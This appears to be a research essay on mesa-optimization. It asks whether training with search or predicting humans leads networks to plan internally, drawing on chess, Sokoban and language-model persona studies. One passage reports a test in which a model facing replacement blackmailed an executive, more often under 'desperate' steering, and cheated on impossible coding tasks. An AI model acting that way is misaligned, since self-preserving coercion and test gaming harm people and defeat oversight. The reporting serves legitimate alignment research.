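These are ratios, so the absolute amounts of computation can be very different. Suppose training takes 10¹⁶ operations and each move takes 10⁹. Ten times as much training adds 9 × 10¹⁶ operations and saves about 930 million per move, so the player has to make nearly 100 million moves before the operations saved equal those added. Jones explains this difference with the same reasoning as the 2019 argument about varied environments, which is that training has to prepare for every position, while a search during play has to deal with only one.

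The exchange rate shows that training can take over optimization that would otherwise happen during play, but it doesn't show what form that optimization takes inside the network. The largest networks had eight layers, too few to run hundreds of evaluations one after another, so they must have replaced much of the search with something more compact. That could be heuristics, a shorter and better-directed internal search, or both.

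Jones trained every network with a search of 64 positions and varied the amount of search only in testing, so the result does not show whether training with search increases or reduces look-ahead. It may also be specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but cites only Jones for the trade-off between training and search.

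### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied search in training and then compared the look-ahead inside the resulting networks. Sokoban would be a good game for this. Agents can learn it well with or without search, and researchers already know how to read and edit their plans. The experiment could train three versions of the same recurrent network:

1. The first learns from rewards, with no search in training or play.
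2. The second learns to match the results of a search, as AlphaZero does.
3. The third always plays with a search, and training scores it on the reward that the network and the search earn together. This needs a search that gradient descent can train through, like the one built into TreeQN.

The search should use the actual rules of Sokoban, so that the versions don't also differ in whether they must learn to predict the game. For the second and third versions, researchers should vary the length of the search and train several networks at each setting.

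Search changes both the positions a network trains on and what it learns to do in them. Li and colleagues propose separating these effects by training four networks, one for each combination of positions from games played with or without the intervention and targets calculated with or without it. The same design would work here if the targets without search came from an already trained policy network.

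Researchers would then turn off all external search and compare the networks on levels that every version can solve. They would measure how far ahead a probe can read the planned moves, how reliably editing the plan changes the agent's actions, and whether the network holds competing plans. The third version may solve few levels without search. That would suggest that it relies on the search, but it would also leave fewer levels for the comparison.

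Built-in search replaces internal look-ahead if the third version has weaker plans than the first and longer searches weaken them further. Search teaches look-ahead if the second version has stronger plans than the first. Both could be true, and the 2019 prediction would then hold for systems that train with the search's help but fail for systems that train to imitate it.

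## Whether predicting humans leads to learned optimization

Learning to imitate a person is like learning to imitate a tree search, because in both cases a network trains on the choices of something that compares options. Hubinger and colleagues thought that predicting people could make mesa-optimization more likely. A commenter on the forum version of their paper pointed out that their short argument for this combined two separate claims: that a network might represent people as optimizers and then use the same machinery for its own decisions, and that a network might predict people by becoming a human-like reasoner.

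### The reuse claim and the imitation claim

The reuse claim needs four premises:

1. A network does its task better if it can predict what people will do.
2. People often choose by comparing options against a goal, so a good predictor of people has to work out which actions serve a given goal.
3. Machinery that works out what serves another person's goal can also work out what serves the network's own.
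4. Training rewards the network for using the machinery in this second way.

For example, a network that drives a car might predict where a pedestrian will cross by representing the pedestrian's destination and comparing routes to it. The network could use the same comparison to steer the car, with the car's own position and destination as inputs.

Hubinger and colleagues argue mainly for the third premise. They write that a system able to reason about optimization is "likely also capable" of optimizing with the same machinery. But a network may have this ability and never use it. If driving well takes only heuristics, training does not reward connecting the route comparison to the steering. The second premise can fail too, because a network can predict what most pedestrians will do from the rule that people cross at crossings.

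Another commenter objected that such a network would contain an optimizer rather than be one, since some other part of it would decide when to predict people and when to plan. A co-author of the paper replied that the important question was whether the learned algorithm optimized internally. If it did, it could use that optimization for prediction, planning or both.

The imitation claim has different premises:

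1. Training rewards the network for producing what a person would have produced.
2. A good way to do this is to run a process like human reasoning, including human-like motives.
3. Human reasoning involves enough goal-directed search to count as optimization.

This claim underlies the paper's example, in which predicting human behavior might require something similar to human judgment, "complete with internal motives". The commenter who separated the claims was unsure about the second premise. Someone replying in the same thread agreed that the argument probably doesn't apply to most training objectives. They found it more plausible for distinctly human tasks, such as writing fiction or judging criminal cases, but still called it "pretty speculative".

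The two claims also imply different objectives. A network that reuses its machinery could pursue any objective that scored well in training, whereas one that reasons like a person would have motives like a person's.

Psychology offers some support for the idea that predicting others and making decisions share machinery. According to simulation theory, which *Artificial Empathy* (2026) takes as an inspiration, people predict others with their own decision-making instead of a separate theory of how minds work. *Artificial Empathy* also cites mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes a similar design for a robot, which predicts the consequences of its own actions and uses those predictions to anticipate another agent.

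In both cases, however, the ability to make decisions comes first and is then used for prediction. The reuse claim requires a network to learn to predict people first and then use what it has learned to make decisions.

### Why language models became the main test

The 2019 paper focused on reinforcement learning, where people would be part of an agent's surroundings, like the pedestrians. A commenter noted that it contained little about networks that learn only to predict, which might also become mesa-optimizers if their data were varied enough. Language models fit that description. People wrote most of the text they learn from, so predicting people is nearly their whole task, which satisfies the first premise of both claims.

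Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. To continue the story well, a model has to take into account what each of them knows and wants. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters, which they call "personas", in pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into a product, then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant.

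They credit the idea to earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus in *Simulators* (2022), Jacob Andreas in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), and Hubinger and others in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023).

On this view, a character is distinct from the network that simulates it. David wants the job, but the network only continues the text plausibly. If the network searched for the action that would best serve David, it would be optimizing in the 2019 sense, but its objective would come from the story and would change with a different story. The 2019 paper focused more on a network that keeps the same objective across situations.

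A network might imitate people because imitation serves a goal it is already optimizing for, or it might optimize only because it is imitating people who do. A commenter in a later forum discussion drew this distinction and thought that existing language models were clearly closer to the second kind, since the easiest way to get them to optimize was to have them imitate human optimization.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all goal-directed behavior in an AI assistant comes from its personas. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to serve them. In between, post-training might produce a simple mechanism for choosing personas. A model trained to keep users engaged could switch from one persona to another until it found one that held the user's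 attention. This would be a search whose objective did not belong to any of the personas.

### Evidence that assistants reuse personas

Several studies that Marks and colleagues summarize suggest that the Assistant draws on characters the model learned in pretraining. Wang and others (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior. One internal feature affected the misalignment most, and strengthening or suppressing it changed how badly the model behaved. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Chen and others (2025) found directions in a model's activity for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. These directions caused the corresponding behavior, whether the trait came from training or from the prompt.

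Similar evidence exists for the Assistant's ordinary character. Before post-training, models already have a direction that separates the Assistant from other personas, and at that stage it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

These findings may overstate how often models reuse features learned in pretraining because, as Marks and colleagues point out, those features may be easier to interpret than ones learned later. The findings also concern character traits, and a model can represent a character as malicious and write accordingly without comparing the consequences of different malicious plans.

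One experiment by Marks and colleagues is harder to explain as the Assistant speaking in character. They wrote messages in which a user flips a coin to decide which of two tasks the model will do, and stopped just before the result. In one, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, it consistently favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before post-training gave each side about an even chance.

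So preferences that govern the Assistant's choices can also affect what the model predicts in the user's messages. The network might be steering events toward an outcome it prefers, or post-training might have changed its predictions of the user's text as a side effect. The second explanation involves no search, and the percentages alone do not rule it out.

### Networks that learn from human chess games

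Chess is a simpler setting for studying imitation. Researchers can train a network only to predict human moves, they know how strong the players were, and they already have methods for finding look-ahead.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen trained a network to predict the written moves of 16 million online games, one character at a time, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Linear probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activity with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for an untrained network. When Karvonen erased a piece from the network's internal board, 92% of its next moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with about 41% without the edit.

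The network also represented how good the players were. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the network's average activity in games between weak players from its average activity in games between strong players. Karvonen added this vector to the network's activity, or subtracted it, while the network played against the weakest level of Stockfish.

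| Start of the game | Wins without an edit | Wins with skill added | Wins with skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The gain in the second row is probably large because random moves look like a beginner's, so the network continues the game as a beginner would. Adding skill makes it imitate better players. This is a small example of the persona view, since how well the network plays depends partly on whom it imitates.

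Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate influences which move it chooses in the last layers. That would require the network to tell stronger moves from weaker ones, but it could do so with heuristics. The probes tested for the current board and the players' skill, not future moves, so they are not evidence of look-ahead.

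### Playing better than the people it imitates

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows why a network might not need reasoning of its own to beat everyone it learned from. The researchers trained networks with 50 million parameters on chess games between players below a chosen rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when run at a very low temperature, a setting that makes a model nearly always pick its most likely move.

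A network can outplay the players it imitates without looking ahead, because its most likely move works like a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular blunder, different for each player. A network that imitates all three gives the best move a 40% chance and each blunder 20%. It does no better than the players if it picks moves at random in those proportions, but it is right every time if it always picks the most likely move.

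This works only if the players make different mistakes. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. Low temperature also helped most in a small number of positions, which is consistent with this explanation. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues say their results are evidence of removing errors, not of new abstract reasoning.

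Voting does not explain everything the network does. After about 15 moves, nearly every game is unique, so the network has no record of how other players handled the same position and has to predict what they would have done. It might do this with heuristics or by looking ahead, and its rating is not enough to tell which.

The same is true of the Maia networks, which also imitate human players. Zhang and colleagues measured Stockfish's strength by playing it against three Maia networks, trained on players rated from 1100 to 2000, but did not test whether the networks plan.

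### Modeling how far a player looks ahead

The second premise of the reuse claim says that a good predictor of people has to model their search. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, provide some evidence that this helps. A standard way to model imperfect decisions is to assume that people choose the best action with some random error:

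probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

A larger β means fewer mistakes. The formula depends on how good an action is, but not on how hard it is to find. Suppose a beginner could force checkmate in one move in one game and in five moves in another. If the winning moves are equally valuable and the alternatives are equally bad, the formula gives the beginner the same chance of finding the winning move in each game.

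Jacob and colleagues instead assume that people run a search and stop after a certain amount of computation. Their method infers both the goal and the amount of search from a person's actions. They first tried it on artificial agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for the standard formula. The test was favorable because the agents used exactly the kind of search the method assumed.

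Jacob and colleagues modeled human chess players using Monte Carlo tree search. Across their three tasks, including chess and describing colors to a partner, their method predicted behavior at least as well as the standard formula. The amounts of search it inferred were also related to measures such as players' skill.

This suggests that human moves contain information about how far ahead the player looked, which a network could use to predict those moves better. But Jacob and colleagues built the search into their model. Their result supports the premise that modeling search is useful, but leaves open whether a network would learn to do so through training.

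The methods that revealed look-ahead in Leela could settle this for a network like Karvonen's. Researchers could disrupt the network's representation of a later move, see whether its present move changes, and repeat the test after adding or subtracting skill. If the network models players as searchers, the disruption should affect its present move more when it is imitating a strong player. If it instead uses better heuristics for stronger players, adding skill could improve its moves without increasing that effect.

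### Looking for shared machinery

Researchers could test the reuse claim directly by editing a feature that represents another agent's goal. If the claim is right, the edit should change what the network predicts that agent will do, and it should change the network's own choice in the same way when the network is the one acting. To show that the network reuses a search, and not only a concept, researchers would also have to find the same steps for generating and comparing options in both cases.

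The closest evidence concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the model's internal activity over the stories for that emotion and subtracting the average across all emotions. The vectors were therefore based entirely on stories about characters.

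They then added these vectors to the model's activity while it acted as the Assistant. In one test, the Assistant learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail 22% of the time. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. In programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted the same vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it.

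The vectors also affected milder choices. When the researchers asked the model which of two activities it preferred, adding the "blissful" vector to an activity made the model more likely to choose it, and adding the "hostile" vector made the model less likely to.

The model therefore uses some of the same representations to write about a character's emotions and to choose the Assistant's actions. In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues in which the two speakers felt different emotions, and derived separate vectors for the current speaker and the other speaker. The vectors for the current speaker were nearly the same whether that speaker was the human, the Assistant or an invented person, but they were nearly unrelated to the vectors for the other speaker.

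This result fits the imitation claim better than the reuse claim. The model seems to have one set of emotion representations for whoever is speaking, whether that is the Assistant or any other character. While writing one speaker's words, it uses a different set to track the other's feelings. In the driving example, this would be like representing the car's destination with one set and the pedestrian's with another. However, the two sets are organized in similar ways, and the model could still use the same search procedure for both.

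Emotions also differ from goals. A vector for desperation can make a model more willing to do something extreme without representing what the model is trying to achieve. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a reply to this work, argues that the vectors influence what the model writes but do not reorganize its attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. If that is right, even a close match between a character's emotions and the Assistant's would reveal little about how either pursues a goal.

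### Separating human prediction from everything else

Even clear evidence of search in a language model would not show that predicting people caused it. Human text covers many subjects and problems, and developers train large models on it. Hubinger and colleagues expected both variety in the data and model capacity to favor search, regardless of who wrote the data.

An assistant may also acquire search during post-training, from reinforcement learning that rewards it for solving problems, instead of from the people it imitated. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting evidence about how much post-training adds. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their earlier training data, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new ones. A commenter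 on the persona selection model also suggested that much more reinforcement learning might distort the original persona. Comparing a model before and after post-training would help to separate the effects of imitation from those of post-training, as it did in the coin-flip experiment.

Networks can learn to plan without predicting people. The Sokoban agents learned from rewards in a game with no people in it, and the path-merging network learned from randomly generated graphs. Both developed procedures that look much more like search than anything researchers have found in the networks that imitate human chess players. Marks and colleagues also note that networks can learn superhuman chess and Go without human games, so whatever agency those networks have cannot come from human personas.

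The 2019 reasoning may not depend on humans, since the only premise it uses about people is that they are optimizers. One commenter extended it to any network that has to predict other optimizing systems. Leela's network fits this broader version, because it learned to predict the choices of a search program and developed some look-ahead.

Researchers could test both versions in chess by training identical networks to predict three kinds of player: people, a weakened search program, and a program that follows fixed rules without searching. All the players would need to be equally strong, so the people and the search program would have to be weak enough for the rule-following program to match. The three sets of games would also need to be equally large and varied. If predicting optimizers encourages look-ahead, the networks trained on people and on the search program should both look ahead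 more than the one trained on the rule-following program. If something particular to human reasoning matters, the network trained on people should also differ from the one trained on the search program.
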